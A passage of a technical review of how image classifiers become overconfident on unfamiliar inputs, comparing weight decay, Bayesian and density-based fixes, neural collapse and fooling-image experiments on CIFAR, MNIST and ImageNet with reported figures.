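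Despite this result, retraining with strong weight decay need not make a Bayesian network more confident, because the average weights would shrink too. In logistic regression with a very large λ, the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, but its standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√λ. The sign of the weight therefore becomes uncertain, and confidence tends to one half everywhere, including on the data. Kristiadi and colleagues set the prior separately after training, choosing the value that best combined a good fit to familiar images with low confidence on uniform noise.

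On a task with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, the method reduced mean confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 from 0.989 to 0.506, almost the minimum of 0.5. It also reduced confidence on familiar images, from 0.963 to 0.764. With all ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence on the noise fell from 0.987 to 0.174. The method needed no retraining and took 23 seconds to set up.

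However, it failed on the ten MNIST digits, where mean confidence on the scaled noise remained at 0.999. A version with uncertain weights in every layer, which needs more computation, reduced that confidence to 0.556. The proof covers only two classes, and even there the limit can be close to 1.

The limit exists because the average score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function to each logit, with variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the average, and confidence tends to 1/K for K classes. The added variance is negligible near the origin, where the data lie after suitable centring and scaling, so ordinary predictions hardly change. This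 guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite distance, which images may never approach because their pixel values are bounded. The paper therefore also describes a version that adds uncertainty based on the network's internal features, to improve behaviour closer to the data.

### Building distance into the classifier

Meinke and Hein leave the ReLU network as it is but combine its probabilities with an estimate of where the data lie. They fit two densities, one to familiar images and one to a broad collection of other images. Let R be the familiar density at x divided by the other density. When both sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability of class k becomes

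(R × p_k + 1/K) / (R + 1),

where p_k is the network's softmax probability. If a ten-class network is completely certain, the combined confidence is 0.991 at R = 100 and 0.109 at R = 0.01. The class with the highest probability never changes.

Each density is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves, and every curve for the other images is wider than every curve for the familiar ones. Far from the data, R therefore falls towards zero and confidence falls towards 1/K. As with RBF networks, an explicit distance can be given beyond which confidence is almost 1/K. The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence for a whole neighbourhood of an image, which no search within that neighbourhood can exceed.

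Meinke and Hein found it crucial not to apply weight decay to the parameters of the densities, which describe where the data are and how widely they spread. Pulling these parameters towards zero would misplace the confident region.

The combined model's test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for the ordinary network. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was 0.942, slightly below the 0.953 of outlier exposure alone. The guarantee protects against noise, but the broad collection of outliers probably accounts for most of the benefit on natural photographs. The method's accuracy can also depend on that collection. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with noise, the test error on CIFAR-100 rose to 50.7%.

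Distances between pixels measure the similarity of images poorly, so other methods fit a density to the features a network computes. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on an earlier proof that such a density falls to zero along almost every ray. In the last linear region the features grow in proportion to α, so they move away from the features of all the training examples. The proof requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others in that region, and this condition cannot hold if there are more features than input numbers. The proof also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs at an ordinary distance, whose features may coincide with those of a familiar input.

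### Training on ambiguous images

Tang and colleagues also train for low confidence on artificial inputs, but place these between the training images instead of far away. Their method has four steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns each small training image into a code of 256 numbers.
2. An optimal transport calculation finds the cheapest way to move randomly scattered points onto these codes so that each code receives an equal share. The points that go to the same code form a cell. At the boundary between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another.
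3. The method keeps the 10% of boundaries where the codes on either side differ most in direction. It blends the two codes and turns the result back into an image, which often has features of more than one class.
4. These blends make up half of each training batch, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target.

Choosing the boundaries at random gave higher confidence on unfamiliar images, so the selection helped. The table compares mean confidence under ordinary training and under this method.

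| | CIFAR-10, ordinary / new | CIFAR-100, ordinary / new |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.842 / 0.132 | 0.483 / 0.093 |
| Photographs from the other CIFAR set | 0.860 / 0.648 | 0.563 / 0.619 |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 0.989 / 0.264 | 0.865 / 0.089 |
| *Test error* | *5.8% / 7.5%* | *23.0% / 27.7%* |

The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs fell by about 0.21, whereas training around noise had left it unchanged in Hein and colleagues' experiment. But the CIFAR-100 network became more confident on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the method doesn't reliably reduce confidence on similar images. Training around noise still worked better against optimised noise, with a confidence of 0.100 for CIFAR-10 in the same comparison.

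Tang and colleagues' method raised test error on ImageNet from 23.9% to 26.4%, although they describe it as not sacrificing accuracy. It also made the network more overconfident about familiar ImageNet images, raising its average confidence from 0.797 to 0.889 when only 73.6% of its answers were right. They report that calibration stayed close to that of the ordinary network, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, because the expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The ImageNet network did become less confident about unfamiliar photographs, by 0.03 to 0.09 depending on the source.

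## Whether confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar natural data

Strong weight decay makes unfamiliar photographs easier to detect only if it lowers confidence more on them than on familiar ones, which would raise the AUROC.

### Why shrinking the logits is not enough

With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the higher logit and the lower one. Multiplying both logits by a positive number c changes the gap to cg, so whichever of two images had the higher confidence still has it. For example, gaps of 4 and 2 give confidences of 0.98 and 0.88, and a quarter of those gaps gives 0.73 and 0.62. AUROC depends only on the order of the images' confidences, so it stays the same. Weight decay can therefore improve a two-class network's AUROC only if it leads the network to compute different features or combine them differently.

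With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can change which of two images has the higher confidence. An image with logits of 8, 6 and 0 has a confidence of 0.88, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91. After the logits are halved, the first image has the higher confidence, 0.72 against 0.69. ODIN, a widely used detector, uses this effect by dividing the logits by a large temperature. It also adjusts each image slightly before scoring it. Like temperature scaling, ODIN requires no retraining.

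Scaling the logits by a different factor for each image is more promising. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) describes a WideResNet with an extra output that predicts this factor. This raised the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.957 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from shrunken photographs of other objects. Weight decay has no such output to adjust, so it can only produce a similar effect by changing the features.

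### Networks trained with different penalties

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of weight decay directly in *Unleashing Mask*. They trained a 40-layer WideResNet and a DenseNet-101, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, on CIFAR-10 with four values of λ. They then measured how well ODIN and the energy score detected unfamiliar images. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and it tends to be higher for familiar images. Unlike softmax confidence, it changes when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount.

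| λ | DenseNet accuracy | DenseNet AUROC, ODIN / energy | WideResNet accuracy | WideResNet AUROC, ODIN / energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93.7% | 0.917 / 0.927 | 93.9% | 0.862 / 0.877 |
| 0.001 | 94.3% | 0.889 / 0.907 | 94.9% | 0.863 / 0.893 |
| 0.01 | 92.1% | 0.908 / 0.909 | 93.2% | 0.881 / 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.866 / 0.868 | 89.9% | 0.844 / 0.870 |

For the DenseNet, the weakest penalty gave the best detection. As λ rose to 0.01, the WideResNet improved by about 0.02 on both scores but lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. At λ = 0.1, both networks did worse on every measure than at 0.0001.

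The improvement in the WideResNet may be due to chance. The table gives no margins of error. The same paper reports an average ODIN score of 0.833 over several runs of the WideResNet with the ordinary penalty, compared with 0.862 in the table. *Average of Pruning* (2023) also reports that AUROC can differ greatly between nearby points in the same training run, and can fall sharply while test error is still improving.

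Zhu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. Detection peaked after about 60 of the 100 passes through the data, although accuracy on test images kept rising. They attribute the later decline to the atypical images that a network learns last, such as those with unclear outlines or cluttered backgrounds. To test this, they took networks from the 60th pass and trained them further on either typical or atypical images. With 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, the WideResNet's AUROC was 0.720 after further training on typical images and 0.666 after further training on atypical ones.

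They then raised the training loss of finished networks so that the networks would forget the atypical images. The WideResNet's energy AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.877 to 0.917, while its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet's AUROC did not improve and its accuracy fell by ten points. Fitting the training data less closely can therefore help detection, and a strong penalty also makes a network fit less closely. But for the WideResNet, no value of λ in the table did as well as this targeted forgetting.

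Other comparisons show that the effect of weight decay depends on the detector and the network. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a detector that tries to reconstruct a classifier's internal features and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Removing a weight decay of 0.0001 from a DenseNet raised AUROC in eight of ten comparisons. For CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose from 0.976 to 0.980, but accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. For CIFAR-100, average AUROC rose from 0.951 to 0.969, and accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. This detector works best when the classifier is extremely confident about familiar images, so it has more to gain from weaker regularisation than most detectors.

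In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the classifier scores each class by the angle between the features and that class's weights. Removing weight decay from the last layer alone raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.913 to 0.958 on CIFAR-100. In a version with one more layer before the output, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.947 to 0.899 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.876 to 0.870 on CIFAR-100. Since the length of the weights does not affect the class scores, weight decay must have changed the course of training, as it does in layers with batch normalisation.

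*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks and found that the AUROC, averaged over detectors, rises and then falls slightly as accuracy on familiar images improves. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, attribute the fall to training recipes that improve accuracy through strong regularisation, such as mixup and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another). The result is therefore only indirect evidence about weight decay.

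In the 56 networks, softmax confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones far better than from misclassified ones. A strong penalty that causes more mistakes could therefore harm detection by adding to the familiar images that softmax confidence confuses with unfamiliar ones. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features depended less on accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.891 for correctly classified images and 0.840 for misclassified ones.

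### Neural collapse

Late in training, once a network fits nearly all its training labels, the features entering its last layer often form a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, about 96 degrees for ten classes. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. The network then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, much as the untilted linear classifier does, but using features instead of pixels.

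Weight decay favours this pattern. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a proof that only this arrangement minimises the penalised loss in a simplified model where training can set each example's features directly. The case where the penalty also applies to the features shows part of the reason. Without a penalty, longer features and weights always lower the loss, so there is no best arrangement. With the penalty, each example's penalised loss is a convex loss plus the squared length of its features, which has a single minimum for any given last layer. Examples of the same class have the same label, so they share that minimum and end up with the same features.

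In the model, the features of each class coincide at any λ above zero, until the penalty is so strong that everything shrinks to zero. The model therefore doesn't imply that a stronger penalty causes more collapse. In a real network, a penalty that leaves many training images misclassified might even prevent collapse.

Collapse could help detection because tight clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar images to fall into. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) tested this idea on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Across the layers of one network, more collapse went with better detection (correlation 0.77) but made the features less useful for learning new classes.

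They then built networks in two parts. In the first, an extra loss term pushed neighbouring examples' features apart, which limits collapse. The second consisted of layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones. Spread measures variation within classes relative to variation between them, so a lower value means more collapse. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would give an error of 95%.

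| Network | Error on familiar images, ordinary / new | Spread, ordinary / new | Detection error, ordinary / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2% / 12.6% | 0.77 / 0.39 | 94.9% / 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.4% / 16.1% | 1.11 / 0.34 | 97.4% / 69.7% |
| Small vision transformer | 31.8% / 32.0% | 2.47 / 2.75 | 90.2% / 83.2% |

The improvements are large, but the first two ordinary networks detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, so they were easy to beat. The vision transformer also improved, even though its features became less collapsed. In VGG17, replacing the two fixed layers with a single one lowered the spread slightly, to 0.38, but raised the detection error to 87.4%, so something besides the amount of collapse must matter. When the training procedure was kept the same, fixing the weights of the second part instead of training them lowered the spread from 0.50 to 0.39 and the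 detection error from 74.0% to 65.1%.

Harun and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.05 throughout their main experiments, so they controlled collapse by other means, including label smoothing to encourage it. Lee and Cheon had found that label smoothing worsens detection at every strength, which is hard to explain if collapse always helps detection.

Collapse can also discard information. If a network trained on cats and lorries keeps only the features that separate the two, pulling the cats closer together does not move unfamiliar dogs away from them. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) tests an extra loss term that should counter this by training the network to keep enough information in its features to reconstruct the image. Detection AUROC rose as this term became stronger, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for one trained on house numbers.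 Even a weak version helped, without noticeably reducing accuracy.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that collapse often appears in the training images but not in the test images, so it may reveal more about the optimiser than about behaviour on new data. They also found that detection scores based on class averages or decision boundaries do better when features are more collapsed, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data do better when features are less collapsed. So even if a stronger penalty did increase collapse, it might improve one detector and worsen another.

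### Weak responses and constant guesses

One explanation for why confidence can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is that unfamiliar inputs lack the features the network has learned to detect. A unit that responds to wheels or fur has a small activation when neither is present, so the logits stay close together, which lowers confidence.

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides evidence for this account. In one test, on cropped photographs of scenes, its detector at first had an AUROC of 0.075, far below chance. The unfamiliar images produced such short feature vectors that even a poor reconstruction had a small error, so the detector scored them as more familiar than the familiar images. Dividing the error by the length of the vector raised the AUROC to 0.981. The classifier was trained without weight decay, so a weak response to unfamiliar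 images does not depend on weight decay.

Another account holds that, as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output drifts towards the best constant prediction, one that ignores the input. Under the usual loss, this prediction gives each class its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, which is the lowest possible confidence. If 90% of the training images are cats, however, the constant prediction is "cat" with a confidence of 0.9.

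The accounts are compatible. If the features shrink towards zero, the output depends almost entirely on the last layer's biases, which training may have set close to values that reproduce the class frequencies. The theorem about ReLU networks does not contradict this, because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit, not ordinary photographs.

If unfamiliar images already produce weak responses, a penalty that shrinks every response equally does not improve the separation. A penalty could help, though, if it removed responses that the training data do not support. Suppose the last layer has a weight of 0.5, left over from its random starting values, on a feature that is zero for every training image. This weight does not affect predictions on the training images, so only the penalty changes it. With the step size and number of updates that Galloway and colleagues used on house numbers,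 it shrinks to 0.43 at λ = 0.0005 and to 0.03 at λ = 0.01. If an unfamiliar image gives the feature a value of 10, the weight adds 4.3 to a logit in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

This effect is probably strongest for images very different from the training data. Natural photographs share edges, textures and colours with the training images, so a penalty is unlikely to remove the classifier's responses to those features. But it may remove weak but genuine features that would have helped distinguish a familiar class from a similar unfamiliar one.

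The constant-guess account suggests that too strong a penalty makes confidence worse at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If the penalty removes real responses, it pushes the output for familiar images towards the same constant as the output for unfamiliar ones. Confidence may not even fall if the classes are unbalanced and the penalty excludes the biases.

### When weight decay changes the rule

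*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that weight decay removes leftovers from training. The researchers trained 270 small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The equal-count rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nested rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after its partner.

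All the transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings where the two rules give different answers, such as "))((", and counted "false", the nested rule's answer, as correct. A network that follows the equal-count rule therefore scores 0%.

Of the 30 one-layer transformers trained without weight decay, 18 followed neither rule on the new strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. This scored about 55% because about that share of the new strings began with a closing parenthesis. All 60 one-layer transformers trained with weight decay, at a λ of 0.001 or 0.01, followed the equal-count rule. Weight decay therefore lowered the score from about 55% to 0%, but it replaced a crude shortcut with a rule that fits all the training data.

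The first-symbol rule would have mislabelled about a quarter of the familiar strings, so the networks cannot have relied on it there. The researchers suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule had scored the same 55% earlier in training. If so, weight decay would work by removing the leftover rule.

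The rule that weight decay favours also depends on the number of layers. Weight decay pushed two-layer transformers towards the nested rule and three-layer ones towards the equal-count rule. The study shows that weight decay can change how a network classifies unfamiliar inputs while accuracy on familiar ones stays almost perfect, which rescaling the logits cannot do. But it did not test whether confidence separated familiar strings from new ones, and the new strings had a correct answer among the available labels, which a photograph of an unknown object would not.

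### Does a classifier have the information it needs?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that training changes of this kind cannot fix the underlying problem, because a classifier learns features that distinguish its own classes from each other, and these may not distinguish them from everything else. They separate doubt about an input's label from doubt about its source. They trained an 18-layer ResNet to recognise aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

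Their other main objection is that confidence is an unreliable sign of familiarity. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose even though the photographs are familiar. When the researchers compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, AUROC fell to about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

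They also tested popular remedies. Training on outliers improved detection on most of their benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images. Bayesian uncertainty about the last layer became less useful as training data grew, because uncertainty about the weights shrank. Larger networks and more data helped, but slowly.

To estimate how well any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell about 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is too strong, because a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one can't. The limit also applies only to one network's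 features, and a different training method can produce different features.

The same reasoning applies to a weight penalty. It gives the network no information about dogs, and it discourages the network from keeping features that do not help with the training labels. This may remove a misleading response, but it cannot add a distinction that the network has not learned.

The best reply to the critique is that detectors can be useful even if they don't always measure the right thing. Many unfamiliar images do lack familiar features, and AUROCs of 0.9 or more on standard tests show that relying on this often works. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also argue that one can predict which detectors will do well. They took eight measurements of collapse from each network's training images and used them to shortlist detectors, without any unfamiliar data for that network. The method could be trained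 on one type of network and applied to another. The performance gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap when the strongest single detector was used for every network.

This reduces the guesswork in choosing a detector, but it doesn't resolve the dog example, because the best available detector may still be poor. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes usually improves detection. First training a network to tell dogs from cats encourages it to learn features that distinguish them, whatever penalty is used in later training.

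## What optimised fooling images look like with and without strong regularisation

Besides natural photographs, researchers test classifiers with fooling images, which they make by starting from noise and changing it step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class. They stop after a fixed number of steps or once the probability reaches a target, then record the confidence and look at the image. The recorded confidence is only a lower limit on the highest confidence the network can give, because a longer or better search might find a higher one.

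### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen and colleagues tested LeNet on handwritten digits and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on ImageNet. They used gradient steps to make images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence but people mostly could not recognise. They also used evolutionary searches, which change images at random and keep the best one found for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced static. The other evolved formulas that set each pixel's colour from its position, and produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

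| Network | Evolved images | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Static | 99.99% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Patterns | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Static | 21.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Patterns | 88.1% |

AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7%, about the same as for the patterns. The search was less successful with static, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes it still found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

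Many patterns contained features of their target class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image combined orange with the blue of water. An image only needs features that distinguish its class from the others, so the search doesn't have to produce a whole object. Many patterns also repeated the same element, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence a little.

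How a fooling image looks also depends on the method used to search for it. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the image 1% of the way back towards the average ImageNet picture at each gradient step, the results became more recognisable for the same network, and average confidence was still 98.6%. A fair comparison between two networks therefore has to use the same search method for both.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that making fooling images doesn't require an elaborate search. A network trained on MNIST gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98% of 10,000 plain noise samples, and its confidence on those averaged 93%. A CIFAR-10 network gave some class a probability above 0.5 for 93% of noise samples, labelling half of these "frog" and none "aeroplane". A single gradient step from noise produced a chosen label 75% of the time on average, ranging from 25% for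 aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

### Adding a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make an MNIST network harder to fool by retraining it with its fooling images in an extra class, adding newly evolved ones in each round. The median confidence on new fooling images was 99.99% for the original network and 99.15% for the fifteenth, by which time about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. Median confidence fell below 80% for two of the networks in between, but each time it was back above 97% for the next network.

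Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images, the network's median confidence in new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures as fooling images. People had made these with the same kind of pattern generator, by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The network had therefore learned to detect the generator's style, which differs more from photographs than from handwritten digits.

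Training on plain noise has a similar limitation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, this training eliminated errors on noise without reducing accuracy on digits, but noise altered by a single gradient step could still fool the network.

The MNIST networks and the retrained ImageNet network all used a weight decay of 0.0005, so weight decay of ordinary strength does not prevent fooling images.

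### Digits from a strongly penalised network

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway and colleagues tested a penalty 1,000 times as strong. They count a network as failing if it is highly confident about an image that still looks like noise.

A small convolutional network was trained on MNIST with λ = 0.5, and images were then optimised for each digit over 100 gradient steps. Each step changed a pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel could go from black to white over the 100 steps. The resulting images looked like handwritten digits, and the network classified them with 35.2% to 52.2% confidence.

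They ran the same test on networks that Madry and colleagues had released after adversarial training. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks gave 100% confidence to images that were close to noise, as did versions without adversarial training. The images had some traces of the classes. A few of the digits were almost identifiable, and the CIFAR-10 images for "ship" had more blue near the corners.

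Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, confirmed that adversarial training did not prevent fooling images for digit classifiers. They started from noise and altered the image until the network gave a chosen digit a probability above 0.9. Both an ordinary network and the adversarially trained one from Madry and colleagues reached this confidence on unrecognisable images.

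The paper's own model gives every digit almost the same probability when it can't reproduce an image well. It has a separate generator for each digit and scores each digit by how well its generator reproduces the image. The model then adds a constant to every score before turning the scores into probabilities. If no generator reproduces the image well, the constant outweighs the differences between the scores. Adding the constant to ordinary networks didn't help, so the benefit came from the generators.

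The model was 99.0% accurate on digits, but a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54%. Schott and colleagues warn that the model's structure prevents the usual gradient calculation, so it may be easier to attack with a better search method.

The strongly penalised network's 35–52% confidence on the generated images is hard to interpret because Galloway and colleagues do not report its confidence on real digits. If that is also about 50%, the network treats the generated images much like real ones, but if it is 95%, the network is far less confident about the generated images.

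The judgement that the images look like digits is also informal. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes find features of a class in a fooling image once they knew the intended class. In a stricter test, people would say what each image shows without that hint.

### The CIFAR-10 follow-up

The same paper also reports recognisable images for a CIFAR-10 network, with 28.6% to 53.6% confidence. The network had a penalty of 0.05 on its first and last layers, but it also had adversarial training, so the result can't be credited to the penalty alone. The network labelled only 56% of ordinary test images correctly.

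In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway and colleagues trained two four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 using the same procedure, except that one used weight decay (λ = 0.001) and the other did not. They started from nearly uniform grey images with slight noise and took 50 gradient steps towards each class. For both networks, the noise came to resemble training pictures without their fine detail. Confidence ranged from 41% to 81% with weight decay and from 32% to 63% without it.

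Higher confidence is consistent with their standard, since the images resembled their classes, but it is some evidence against the claim that weight decay keeps a network unsure about fooling images. The comparison is also no evidence that weight decay produced the resemblance, because the images from the network without it resembled their classes too.

The penalty may have raised confidence by making the search easier. Weight decay made the network's first-layer filters smoother. In a smoother network, the direction that raises a class's probability changes less from one step to the next, so 50 steps can make more progress. When Galloway and colleagues attacked real images, repeated steps were hardly more effective than a single step against the penalised network, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, a longer search would narrow the gap.

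The difference could also be partly chance, because each range gives only the lowest and highest confidence among ten images. A λ of 0.001 is also only two to ten times the usual strength, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties like the one used on MNIST.

### One step of increasing size

Galloway and colleagues also measured how often a single gradient step from noise produces a chosen label. They used 1,000 noise images, took a step from each image towards each of the ten classes, and repeated this for different step sizes ε on the 0–255 pixel scale. A step counted as a success if the chosen class then had the highest probability. Steps with no effect would succeed 10% of the time, because each noise image's label already matches one of the ten targets.

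For the penalised network, the success rate peaked at a step size of about 20 and then fell almost exponentially, while the ten probabilities stayed nearly equal throughout. At ε = 16, close to the peak, no chosen class reached a probability of 0.5. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, single steps had passed that threshold 75% of the time. For the WideResNet from Madry and colleagues, the success rate rose sharply and then levelled off, and the gap between the two highest probabilities was more than twice the penalised network's at every step size.

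A simple explanation for the fall in success is that the gradient describes the network accurately only near the starting image. A larger step switches some ReLU units on and others off, after which the same direction may no longer favour the chosen class. Galloway and colleagues attribute the fall to moving away from the data, but the noise is already unlike any photograph.

Suppose the chosen class starts 1 logit behind its closest rival and gains 0.1 for each unit increase in ε, so that it leads by 1 at ε = 20. If a hidden unit then switches on and turns the gain into a loss of 0.05, the lead is gone by ε = 40. Success would peak and fall for reasons unrelated to the training data. Galloway and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the WideResNet's success rate levelled off.

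The nearly equal probabilities are better evidence for the small network, since they mean that it remained unsure even when the step succeeded. However, one step is a weak search. Fifty small steps from grey noise brought the same network to 41–81% confidence, so a single step misses inputs that the network classifies confidently. The gap between the network's two highest probabilities also grew slightly with ε, as expected of a ReLU network far from its data.

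### What else could explain the recognisable images

The networks that produced recognisable images differ from the others in more than their weight penalty.

| Network | Training | Confidence | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | λ = 0.5 | 35–52% | Digits |
| Small with one-bit weights, MNIST | λ = 0.05 on first layer | 46–78% | Digits |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | Adversarial training | 100% | Near noise |
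| Small, CIFAR-10 | λ = 0.05 on first and last layers, adversarial training | 29–54% | Resemble the class |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | λ = 0.001, label smoothing, adversarial training | 41–81% | Resemble the class |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, adversarial training | 32–63% | Resemble the class |
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 100% | Near noise |

The evidence that the penalty makes fooling images look more like real examples is strongest on MNIST. The network's small size alone doesn't explain its digit-like images, because LeNet is also small and gave 99.99% confidence to unrecognisable images. However, LeNet's images came from an evolutionary search, and Galloway and colleagues do not report results for their own small network without the penalty.

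Galloway and colleagues found that networks with one-bit weights, where each weight can take only two values, always seemed to produce plausible pen strokes, whatever the other training settings. Severely limiting what the weights can represent may therefore have the same effect as a strong penalty. The researchers also expect MNIST to be an easy case, because digits vary in relatively few ways and the training set covers that variation densely.

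On CIFAR-10, label smoothing probably accounts for some of the low confidence, since it lowers the target confidence even for real images. The WideResNet also has about 250 times as many weights as the small network and far more layers, so comparing the two does not isolate the penalty's effect.

Adversarial training could explain the recognisable appearance. The description of the training procedure implies that both small networks in the follow-up were trained this way after the first 50 passes through the data. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) reports that changing an existing image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen class makes the image resemble that class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) states that maximising a class score adds meaningful features under an adversarially trained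 classifier, but makes imperceptible and meaningless changes under an ordinary one.

These findings seem to conflict with the noise-like images from the networks of Madry and colleagues. The starting point of the search may explain part of the difference, because adversarial training constrains the network most strongly near real images, and a search from random noise begins far from them. The size and number of steps could also matter.

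Separating these causes would require training the same network with every combination of weight decay, label smoothing and adversarial training, then running the same long search on each version. The published experiments cover only a few of these. They support a link between a very strong penalty and digit-like images on MNIST, but they don't establish that weight decay has this effect on photographs.

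### When the search recovers training images

A fooling image can also resemble a class because the network has memorised training images from that class. Galloway and colleagues found this in a wider version of their CIFAR-10 network, with 64 filters in the first layer and 128 in each of the next two. Weight decay and adversarial training had left many of the filters empty, but the search could still recover some training images from the network in fine detail. They point out that this would be a security risk if the training data were private, such as photographs of users' faces.

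They therefore halved the number of filters in each layer, which cut the network from about 722,000 weights to 185,000. This was roughly the largest network they could regularise enough to prevent memorisation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the original network has about as many weights as 235 pictures have numbers, and the smaller one about as many as 60 pictures have. Neither could store all 50,000 training pictures, but a network can memorise a few of them.

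A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what a class looks like in general. The CIFAR-10 network in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* also had 64 filters in its first layer, so some of its images may have been partial copies of training pictures. But its penalty had emptied about 72% of those filters, leaving roughly 18 in use, which may have limited how much it could memorise. Comparing each fooling image with the most similar training pictures would help show whether it was copied, but neither paper reports doing this.

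### Fooling images in 2025

Fooling images still work on widely used classifiers. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. Their search changes only a few pixels of a blank image and needs no access to the networks' weights. They then added a "fooling" class, retrained the networks with 10,000 fooling images, and ran the search again with up to three times as many queries. The table shows median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

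| Network | Original | With a "fooling" class |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.99% |

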